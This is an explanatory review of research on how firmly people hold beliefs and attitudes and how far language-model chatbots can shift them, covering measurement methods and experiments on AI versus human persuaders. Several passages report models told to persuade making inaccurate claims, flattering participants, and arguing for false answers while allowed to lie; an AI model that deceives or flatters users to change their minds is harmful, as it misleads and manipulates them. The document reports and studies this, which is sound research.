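# Which human commitments resist persuasion by AI and which give way easily

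## What a commitment is and how resistance to persuasion is measured

Resistance to persuasion is a person's tendency to keep a belief, preference, loyalty or course of action when someone tries to change it. Social psychologists have studied it since at least the 1960s, and in the last few years they have begun to study persuasion by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot can argue with thousands of people at once on almost any topic, and researchers can choose its instructions and keep a full record of what it wrote. The earlier research explains why some views hold firm, so it also predicts where AI persuasion should fail. Testing those predictions requires clear terms and a way to measure how firmly a person holds a belief or other commitment.

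### Beliefs, attitudes and commitments

The encyclopedia entry *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes believing something as regarding it as true, for example that God exists or that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Psychologists use "attitude" to mean a person's overall evaluation of something, for or against. Thinking that a sugar tax would reduce obesity is a belief, while favouring the tax is an attitude, and a person can have either without the other.

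A commitment is a belief, attitude, loyalty or course of action that a person tends to keep despite reasons or pressure to drop it. Some psychologists use the word more narrowly, for the tie between a person and something they have done. *A Test of a Model for Commitment* (Kiesler and Sakumura, 1966) defined it as a binding of the individual to behavioural acts, and *Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2022) still uses that definition.

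Psychologists explain different kinds of commitment in different ways. Commitments include opinions on public policy, loyalty to a party or another group, and belief in conspiracy theories. They also include moral convictions, which people experience as matters of right and wrong rather than preference, and sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money. People also commit themselves to partners, friends and relatives, and to promises, public stands and actions they have already begun. Other commitments are beliefs that nobody has ever attacked, such as the belief that brushing one's teeth is healthy. These may seem firm only because they haven't been challenged. Psychologists have tried to protect them by inoculation, which means warning people of an attack and showing them a weakened form of it together with a refutation.

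People can hold extreme views weakly. Someone who has never thought about a sugar tax may rate their support at 95 out of 100 in a survey, then drop to 60 after one good objection. Another person may choose 50 and be quite certain that the arguments balance. People can also be certain of something without caring about it. Most people, for example, are sure which city is the capital of France but have no stake in the answer. And a person can act on a view, by signing a petition or knocking on doors, while having doubts about it.

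A single rating of support captures only how extreme a view is, so researchers have to ask about other aspects of commitment. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured people's confidence in their attitude and the importance they gave the issue separately from the attitude itself. Psychologists count both as components of attitude strength. Whether someone has acted on a view is a fact about their past, but an experimenter can also get them to act. Kiesler and Sakumura paid people different amounts to do something consistent with their beliefs, then gave them all a strong message for the other side. Those who were paid more resisted the message less. Under the model being tested, a large payment makes the act less binding.

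### Persuasion and manipulation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon describes persuasion as changing minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation instead deceives people or bypasses their judgement.

Philosophers have found it difficult to say what all manipulation has in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a man who has failed to give a woman convincing reasons to do what he wants. He might then exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Some theories define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure. Defining it as hidden influence covers deception well but covers guilt trips poorly, because people usually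 notice them.

Papers also differ in what they call persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as one type of persuasion. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that others use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is clear enough in theory, but *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that it is hard to apply in practice because many conversations contain both.

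A model told to be as persuasive as possible may use sound evidence in one sentence and an invented statistic in the next. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, fact-checking rated 19% of the models' claims as more inaccurate than accurate. The measured change in attitude combines the effects of accurate and inaccurate claims. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of influence by telling one version of a model to use specific manipulative tactics and another to pursue the same hidden goal without deceiving anyone. They still call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because either kind could have produced it.

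### The standard experiment

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow roughly the same plan. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), for example, participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on three questions, each scored from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again.

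The people in the neutral conversation form the control group. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), another study of this type, a quarter of the participants were controls and chatted with the AI about travel. The effect of persuasion is the persuaded group's average final rating minus the control group's, usually adjusted for people's starting ratings. Suppose both groups begin at 45, the persuaded group ends at 57 and the control group ends at 47. The persuaded group rose 12 points, but the effect is 10 because the control group also rose 2. Random assignment justifies the subtraction. With enough people, it makes the two groups alike in their politics, their certainty and everything else, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

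Without a control group, attitude changes that would have happened anyway can be mistaken for persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) compared several models, some of them trained on conspiracy material and then for persuasiveness. Attitudes shifted by 0.055 on the study's scale in the group that talked to GPT-4 and by 0.056 in the neutral control group, so GPT-4 had no apparent persuasive effect. The most heavily trained model produced a shift of 0.185, about 0.13 more than in the control group.

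Some comparison groups are not neutral. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the controls read information cards that favoured one side, so the effect measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. That effect is not directly comparable with one from a study whose controls talked about travel.

Researchers report effects in a few standard forms, including percentage points (pp), each of which is one point on a 0 to 100 scale. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

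Percentage points can't be compared across studies that use different scales. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled only seven studies, but their outcomes included attitude change, intentions, compliance and support for policies. To compare results like these, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. If the SD is 25 points, a 10-point effect equals 0.4 SD. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, a shift of 0.6 points is also 0.4 SD. In a sample of like-minded people, however, the SD is small, so the same shift in points looks larger when measured in SDs.

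A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gap. When they coached the debaters, the debaters' effect rose by 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. That interval includes zero, so the coaching may have done nothing.

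A moderator is a feature of the person, topic or setting that makes an effect larger or smaller. If party loyalty protects people against AI persuasion, for example, then party loyalty is a moderator. Testing for a moderator takes much more data than estimating an average effect, because it requires comparing two effects, each with its own uncertainty.

### Why resistance is hard to measure

In research on persuasion, resistance most often means little or no change after a message, though Briñol, Tormala and colleagues note that the word has also been used for a mental process, a motive, and a quality of an attitude or a person. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, distinguish the absence of change from motivated resistance, in which people actively try to keep their view. A message can fail because it is a bad message, so the useful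 definition for comparing commitments is relative: one commitment is more resistant than another if the same message has a smaller effect on it.

Different commitments are hard to test with the same message. A chatbot adapts its replies to each person, and the case against a conspiracy theory uses different evidence from the case for a housing policy. If one shifts people by 15 points and the other by 5, the difference could come from the commitments or from the quality of the available arguments. The cleanest comparisons hold the topic and the persuader fixed and vary only how people hold the view.

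The limits of the scale also make it hard to compare people who start at different points. If a chatbot argues for a policy, someone whose support starts at 90 out of 100 can rise only 10 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise 80. If each moves a tenth of the available distance, the first reaches 91 and the second 28. The second has moved eight times as far, but that doesn't show that the first held their view more firmly. If the chatbot argues against the policy instead, the person who starts at 90 has more room to move.

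Published results show this pattern. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 pp overall but 15.2 pp among people who initially disagreed. In the 2026 experiments, AI outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 pp among people a quarter of the way up the range of starting attitudes and by 3.7 pp among people three quarters of the way up. The researchers say this difference may partly reflect "less room for change". Neither result shows that opponents hold their views less firmly than supporters do.

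Researchers can partly correct for limited room to move on the scale. For part of the 2025 work, they chose issues with moderate public support so that few people would start near either end. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, found larger effects among people who initially disagreed with the AI in two of its three persuasive conditions. The results changed little when the researchers excluded participants with extreme opinions and when they used a statistical model suited to scales with fixed ends, so limited room is less likely to explain the whole pattern in that study.

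Regression to the mean is a subtler problem. Any rating contains some noise, from a mood, a misread question or a careless drag of the slider. Some people who give a very low rating do so partly because of noise, and their ratings will tend to rise the next time even if nobody has persuaded them of anything. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) gives an example from physical health scores on a 0 to 100 scale. Among people who received no treatment, the average score of the 34 lowest scorers rose from 36.7 to 44.9 in three months. If a health programme had enrolled those 34 people, evaluators could have mistaken the roughly 8-point rise for an effect of the programme.

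For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected size of this drift is

C × σ × (1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation, ρ is the correlation between the first and second ratings, and C is the number of standard deviations between the selected group's average and everyone's average. For the lowest quarter of a sample, C is about 1.27. On an attitude scale with an SD of 25, a correlation of 0.94, which is what *The AI's Poker Face* found in its control group, gives a drift of about 2 points. A correlation of 0.75 gives about 8, nearly as much as a typical AI conversation achieves. The formula is only a guide when scores bunch up on one side: for Linden's 34 people it predicted a rise of 3.4 points, less than half of what happened.

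A randomized control group deals with the problem because its members drift too, so subtracting their change removes the drift. To learn how far a chatbot moved opponents of a policy, researchers must compare them with opponents in the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of initial opponents ended up on the AI's side, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The gap between AI and humans is sound evidence because participants were randomly assigned to their persuaders. The 48% alone is less informative, because some of those people might have crossed the midpoint even after a chat about something else.

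Matching people on their starting score does not solve this problem and can make it worse. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* warns that adjusting for an imperfect first score can lead to wrong conclusions about who improved more. Suppose party loyalists average 85 in support of their party's policy and other people average 50, and take one person from each group who scored 65. The loyalist's score is probably a little below their true level of support, and the other person's a little above. On a second rating, the loyalist's score will tend to rise and the other person's to fall. If both had been shown a message against the policy between ratings, a careless analyst would conclude that loyalty made people more resistant to it.

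### Resisting, avoiding and drifting back

Suppose three people each rate a policy at 70 in January and again in July. In February, a chatbot tries to argue each of them out of supporting it. The first person reads the arguments and rejects them. The second closes the window after a line or two. The third drops to 55 that afternoon but returns to 70 by July. Only the first resisted the chatbot, in the sense of considering its arguments without changing their rating.

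Fransen and colleagues class the second person's behaviour as avoidance, along with changing the channel during advertisements or crossing the street to dodge a salesperson. People who do engage can resist by disputing the content, questioning the source, giving more weight to whatever suits them, or going over their reasons for the view they already hold. The standard experiment pays people to take part, so it studies those who engage and can't show much about how many would have listened without payment. Simon thinks the difficult part of persuasion is getting someone's attention.

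Researchers can tell whether people drift back to their earlier views only by asking them again later. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Researchers need the early measurement too, because the later one alone would have made these participants look almost unpersuadable.

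## What makes an attitude strong

Two people can rate their support for a sugar tax at 70 out of 100 and react quite differently to the same argument against it. Psychologists explain the difference by attitude strength, which *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) defines as an attitude's durability and impact. A durable attitude resists persuasion and also persists when nobody challenges it. An attitude with impact affects what people do and how they interpret new information. Much of the research builds on a 1995 book that Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick edited.

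Resistance to change is part of the definition of a strong attitude, so an attitude's strength can't explain why it resists change. Researchers therefore look for features they can measure beforehand to predict resistance. Howe and Krosnick listed eleven in 2017. The table gives six of the most studied.

| Feature | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | How sure people are of their attitude | A rating of their confidence in it |
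| Importance | How much they care about it | A rating of how much the issue matters to them |
| Knowledge | How much they know about the subject | A list of the facts and experiences that come to mind, or a rating of how well informed they feel |
| Accessibility | How easily the attitude comes to mind | The time they take to report it |
| Extremity | How far the attitude is from neutral | Distance from the midpoint of the scale |
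| Ambivalence | Having both positive and negative reactions | Separate ratings of the good and bad sides, or a rating of how torn they feel |

High ambivalence usually makes an attitude weaker. High scores on the other five usually go with a stronger one.

### Where the features come from

Certainty has two parts, which are being sure what your attitude is and being sure that it is correct. Someone may know that they dislike opera without thinking that opera lovers are mistaken. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment in which researchers told some students that most of their fellow students shared their view of a new university policy, and told others that very few did. Students who thought they were in the majority became more certain, especially that they were correct, although they had learned nothing new about the policy.

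People attach more importance to an issue when it touches their interests, values or social identity. In one study, participants imagined themselves either in a car accident or on a disappointing holiday, and then drew the scene. Those who drew the accident rated traffic safety as more important. Caring about an issue seems to protect an attitude partly because people who care look for information and think harder about it, so they build up knowledge.

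How much people feel they know about a subject often correlates weakly with how much they actually know. People feel better informed when they have access to the internet, or when they think their friends know a lot about the subject. In one experiment, people read three arguments for a new department store. They felt they knew more about it if they had first read one argument for another store than if they had first read six. Both actual and perceived knowledge still predict some of the effects of attitude strength, such as how closely people's behaviour matches their attitudes.

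Repetition alone can make an attitude more accessible, meaning that it comes to mind more quickly. In one experiment, some participants reported their attitude to a set of puzzles on one form and then copied their answers onto two more. They later reported that attitude faster than participants who had filled in only one form. More accessible attitudes also tend to resist attack better.

Extreme attitudes tend to be firmer too. John Bassili asked people about job quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, raised a point against each view, and asked whether it changed their mind. People adjusted their more extreme views less. But extreme attitudes are sometimes weak. When people choose between two similar options, they often come to like their choice much more, and mild criticism can then undo much of that liking.

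A single rating scale cannot detect ambivalence, because people who see much good and much bad in something may choose the midpoint, as may people who don't care. Researchers get round this by asking for separate positive and negative ratings, P and N. One common formula is

ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

where |P − N| is the size of the difference between the ratings. On scales from 0 to 4, someone who answers 4 and 4 scores 4. Someone who answers 0 and 0 scores 0, and a one-sided answer of 4 and 0 gives −2. These scores correlate only modestly with how torn people say they feel. People can feel torn about a product they like because they suspect it has faults they haven't heard about, or about exercise because they dislike it and wish they didn't.

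### Why the features correlate only loosely

The features that make an attitude strong don't necessarily rise and fall together. *Attitude Strength: One Construct or Many Related Constructs* (Krosnick and colleagues, 1993) examined ten of them, including certainty, importance, knowledge, accessibility and extremity. According to Tormala and Rucker, that research and later work found no single underlying factor. Extremity and knowledge, for example, were hardly correlated, and experimenters can raise people's certainty without changing their ambivalence.

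The features of a strong attitude have different causes, so one can change without the others. Hearing that others agree raises certainty, drawing a car crash raises importance, and copying an answer onto two more forms raises accessibility.

The features of a strong attitude can still follow a similar pattern across a population. In six studies of American adults, Visser and Krosnick, in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, found that people were easiest to persuade in early and late adulthood. Importance, certainty and perceived knowledge were all highest in middle age, which might explain the pattern. But these features differed in how they related to education, gender and race, so a researcher who measured only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about who resists persuasion. In an experiment with AI, for example, certainty or knowledge might protect people's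 attitudes even if importance does not.

### Attitudes formed by careful thought

How people arrive at an attitude also affects its strength. Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s to explain this. Elaboration means thinking about a message and relating it to what one already knows. People do more of it when the subject affects them and when they have the time, concentration and background knowledge. At the high end of this range, which Petty and Cacioppo called the central route, people weigh the arguments and change their minds if they find them good. At the low end, the peripheral route, people rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems expert or likeable.

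In one experiment, students heard that a new exam policy would start in either one year or ten, and they read either strong or weak arguments for it. Students the policy would affect thought about it more, and the quality of the arguments had a bigger effect on their opinions.

The same influence can work by both routes. Tormala and Rucker describe a study in which people in a good mood read about a new pen. Those who expected to make a decision about the pen thought about the message, and their mood made those thoughts more positive. The others took their good mood as a sign that they liked the pen. Both groups ended up with a better opinion of it, but according to the model, the people who thought about the message should hold that opinion longer, defend it better and be more likely to act on it. This is probably because they have connected their attitude to several considerations, so losing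 one leaves the others in place.

Under the model, good arguments should move thoughtful people more than people who barely listen, so thoughtful people are not always hard to persuade. A chatbot could persuade people by either route. Typing replies and getting answers to their own objections may make users think. But some will defer to a system that seems well informed, and the model predicts that their new attitudes will fade sooner.

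Some attitudes rest mainly on feelings, and arguments may be poorly suited to changing them. Leandre Fabrigar and Petty invented an animal, the lemphur, and got some participants to like it by describing its useful qualities and others by arousing warm feelings. They then tried to turn participants against it with either a negative encyclopedia entry or a gruesome account of a lemphur mauling someone. The encyclopedia entry worked better against attitudes based on facts, and the gruesome account worked better against those based on feelings.

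### When resisting makes people more certain

A failed attempt at persuasion can strengthen an attitude. In experiments published in 2002, Zakary Tormala and Petty gave people a message that contradicted their view and asked them to write counterarguments. Everyone read the same arguments, but the experimenters led some people to believe the arguments were strong and others to believe they were weak. Both groups kept their original attitude, but only those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of it than a control group that had read no message. People seem to infer that a view that survives a serious attack is probably right. In follow-up experiments, certainty rose mainly when the message came from an expert and when people had thought hard about it.

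People can also resist a message and become less certain of their own view. In another study that Tormala and Rucker review, students read a message in favour of a campus policy, and the experimenters told them that its writer was one of the policy's few supporters. Most rejected the message, but they became less certain if they believed they had rejected it because of who wrote it and thought this was unfair. People who tried and failed to find fault with a message tended to become more certain of the view it had persuaded them to adopt.

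In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) proposed that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, rather than always protecting the attitude. In three experiments that raised or lowered people's certainty, more certainty made one-sided attitudes harder to change and ambivalent ones easier to change. This may be because a person who is sure of their mixed feelings is also sure that the other side has a point.

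These results make a simple confidence rating harder to interpret, because a high rating could predict either resistance or openness, depending on what the person is confident about. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, report that earlier studies found mixed support for ambivalence or certainty alone as a predictor of stable opinions. Siev and Petty (2026), in *Attitude strength and consumer behavior*, describe conditions under which the usual effects of certainty and ambivalence reverse. Another review, *Attitude Strength: What's New?* (2023), revises the assumption that nearly every persuasion technique works better on weak attitudes.

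### Resistance from knowledge and resistance from distrust

People may ignore a message because they already know a lot, or because they don't believe the source. A simple formula separates these two reasons:

new view = (p × old view + e × message) / (p + e)

A message moves people a fraction e / (p + e) of the distance from their old view to the view it supports, where p is the weight of what they already know and e is the weight they give to the message. Statisticians use the same rule to combine two uncertain estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one.

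Suppose Anna and Ben both rate a policy at 20 out of 100 and hear a case for rating it at 80. Both trust the source, so they give the case a weight of e = 1. Anna knows little about the policy and gives her existing view a weight of p = 1, so she moves to (20 + 80) / 2 = 50. Ben has studied it and gives his a weight of p = 9, so he moves to (180 + 80) / 10 = 26.

Now suppose Anna distrusts the source and gives the message a weight of only 0.25. She moves to (20 + 20) / 1.25 = 32, so she is much harder to persuade even though she knows as little as before.

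One conversation may not show which kind of resistance a person has. Carla also starts at 20. She trusts the source and has p = 4, so she too moves to 32. If a source that both women trust then offers new evidence for 80, with e = 1, Carla moves to 40 because her view now has a total weight of 5. Anna's view has a weight of only 1.25, so she moves to about 53.

The formula doesn't account for ambivalence. It always predicts that people move towards the message, so it cannot describe someone who argues back and ends up more extreme. It also treats p as given, even though people may put a lot of weight on a view they know little about.

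### Testing certainty with an AI that argues for wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that bear on both kinds of resistance. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-5) that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer.

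Higher confidence went with less persuasion in all four experiments. In the first two, the fifth question was one the participant had felt particularly unsure about. Average confidence was 21% in the first experiment, where the AI persuaded 79% of people, and 23% in the second, where it persuaded 89%. In the third experiment, the researchers chose the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The AI argued for the wrong answer and still persuaded 42% of the people who talked to it. When it only displayed the wrong answer as a hint, 17% switched.

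The researchers then pooled the conversations in which the AI's record could not distort a comparison between true and false answers. Using a statistical model, they estimated that among people who were initially right, 82% of those with 50% confidence switched, compared with 60% of those with 90% confidence. Among people who were initially wrong, the share fell only from 83% to 77% over the same confidence range, a difference that could be due to chance.

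Some of this switching isn't persuasion, since unsure people may change their answer on a second try anyway. The researchers' formula for random switching implies that 25% of people with 50% confidence would do so, and 5% of people with 90% confidence. A rough correction is to count only the people who would otherwise have kept their answer. Of those who were right, the AI persuaded about 76% of the less confident people and 58% of the more confident ones. Of those who were wrong, it persuaded about 77% and 76%, so confidence made almost no difference.

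Perhaps people who are confidently right tend to know why they are right, and people who are confidently wrong lack that knowledge. That would mean a larger p for those who were right. But they also heard arguments for a false answer, which may simply have been weaker and had a smaller e. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 gave up their assigned position in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. Excluding the conversations in which the AI gave up made the link between confidence and the advantage of truth slightly stronger, so they don't explain the link, though weaker arguments still might. The researchers also did not assign confidence at random, and the questions people feel sure about may differ in other ways.

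Participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were more confident and more often right, but they did not resist the AI any better. But only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about real experts. People who enjoy effortful thinking did resist better. A score one standard deviation higher on this trait was associated with about 4 percentage points less persuasion. Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting took a willingness to work through fluent, dense arguments and answer them.

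The evidence on distrust is cleaner because the researchers randomly assigned some participants an AI that was always right in the first four conversations and others an AI that was always wrong. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, so they could see how reliable the AI had been. The table shows how many people in those groups the AI persuaded in the fifth conversation.

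| Average confidence in the original answer | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (first experiment) | 95% | 61% |
| 95% (third experiment) | 67% | 21% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the AI argued for a false answer in about half of the fifth conversations in the first experiment and in all of them in the third. Within each row, though, a bad record clearly reduced persuasion. In the third experiment, the success rate of an AI with a bad record was not reliably above chance.

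In the first experiment, people who had seen the AI fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still adopted its answer. The updating formula helps explain why distrust offers little protection to people whose existing view is weak. If that view has a weight of only 0.1, a message with a weight of 0.25 still moves them 71% of the way toward the AI's answer.

Distrust also depended on people being told the right answers. Without that feedback, the AI in the third experiment persuaded 48% of people after being wrong four times and 38% after being right four times, a difference that could be due to chance. In the earlier conversations, people were less willing to accept its false claims than its true ones, but this did not make them warier of the AI.

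Flattery may have made the AI more persuasive without adding any evidence. Persuasion was more likely to succeed when the AI's first message flattered the participant, even after the researchers accounted for how much the participant had disagreed at the start. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

These were factual questions in which participants had little at stake, and the researchers measured persuasion straight after each conversation. Confidence about a physics puzzle also differs from certainty about an attitude. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how well their findings would apply to politics or ethics, where people's views often matter to their identity.

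### What this predicts for AI

If the psychology of attitude strength carries over to AI, chatbots should change minds most on subjects people know little about and rarely think about, which includes much of public policy. Feeling certain should protect people less than knowing the reasons for their view. Someone who is sure mainly because their friends agree would probably give way when a chatbot raises points they can't answer. Chatbots that argue mostly with facts should have less effect on attitudes that rest on feelings.

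Knowledge of a subject should help people resist persuasion from any source, whereas distrust should help only while they recognise the source. Researchers could test this by measuring what people know about a subject, then giving them the same conversation under different labels. A well-informed person and a suspicious person might resist equally when the label names a company they dislike. If the label instead names an organisation they trust, only the suspicious person should become much easier to persuade. Group identity is one common reason to distrust a source.

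One conversation with a chatbot should also affect the next. People who believe they have out-argued a capable AI should become more certain and harder to persuade. People who raise every objection they can think of and get a good answer to each should hold their new view firmly. People who dismiss the arguments only because a machine wrote them may become less certain if they suspect that this was a poor reason.

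If a chatbot tells someone with mixed feelings that their view is well thought out, that person should become easier for it to persuade. The same compliment should make someone with a one-sided view harder to persuade.

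## Policy opinions in conversations with AI

Many people have only weak opinions about policies such as rail fares or planning law, so the psychology of attitude strength predicts that AI will change policy opinions most easily. Researchers have also tested AI persuasion most thoroughly on these opinions.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions, on subjects ranging from immigration to housing. The researchers took many of the positions from topics on the website of the polling company YouGov and had GPT-4o write others, half leaning left and half right. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average conversation moved them 9.4 percentage points toward the model's position. That average includes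 some weakly persuasive models, several of them small enough to run on a laptop.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Talking to a model changed people's minds more than reading a single message it wrote. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 percentage points (pp), and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 pp further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 pp and a conversation added 3.6 pp. But a conversation contains more text than a 200-word message, so some of the gain may come from the extra arguments rather than the chance to reply.

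Larger models tended to be more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although both were the same size.

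Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training designed for persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no reliable difference. They had more success with a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how far a person would change their mind given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 percentage points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models, whose weights anyone can download. It made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on top of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were so alike that selecting among them made little difference.

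The models' instructions also affected how far people moved. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 pp, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 pp, or 27% more. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing (arguing from values the listener already holds) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening without judging them), did worse than telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

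Giving models personal information about participants made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's starting attitude and a written explanation of it. The researchers trained others on data that also included people's age, party, confidence in their attitude and the importance they gave the issue. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no single method added more than 1 point. If people with firm views need quite different arguments from people with loose ones, the models did not produce those arguments.

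Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also less accurate overall than those of the less persuasive August version. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conversations, models made an average of 22.5 fact-checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

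False claims may be a by-product of saying a lot. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive. This test was fairly weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Imitation training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable.

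### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference (0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour). The results varied more than chance would explain, but 12 comparisons were too few to show why. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the comparisons used a single written message, so AI could not benefit from writing faster than a person.

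In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers instructed the models to use information to argue their case. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted participants' views, relative to a neutral chat, and how much further AI shifted them.

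| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | Representative sample of online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected people | Best performers among 1,154 in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
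| 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the positions they expected to argue best, and persuaders in every group except the ordinary people could win prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, the highest estimated effect for any individual human persuader in the first two studies was 9.9 percentage points, about 4 points below AI's.

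AI was also better at winning over opponents. With AI, 48% of them ended up in support, a rate 16.5 percentage points higher than with human persuaders (interval 12.9 to 20.1). This measure counts anyone who crosses the midpoint, so a move from 45 to 55 counts as much as one from 5 to 55, while a move from 5 to 45 doesn't count. It is therefore weak evidence of how many people gave up a firm view.

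The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers made some of the models write about as little as the debaters and wait about as long before replying. These slowed models were 4.2 percentage points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and matched the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Their conversations had almost as many exchanges as those with the unrestricted AI, so its advantage did not come simply from keeping people talking longer.

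### Why many claims persuade

Both sets of experiments suggest that a persuader's success depends heavily on how many fact-checkable claims it makes. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight instructions and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. In 2026, the restrictions cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, an announcement of several studies, describes election experiments in which models also relied mainly on facts and evidence.

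Participants' own ratings fit this explanation. They rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Among human persuaders, those who said they relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

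The evidence still does not show that claims cause persuasion. The restrictions changed the length and speed of the AI's replies as well as the number of claims, and the eight instructions changed its style and choice of arguments. Claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. But the 89% figure is about differences between group averages, so we can learn from it which persuaders did well but almost nothing about which listeners gave way.

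If claims do explain the difference, their returns diminish. The slowed AI moved people about 9.7 percentage points with 12 claims, or about 0.8 points per claim. The next 25 claims added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 each.

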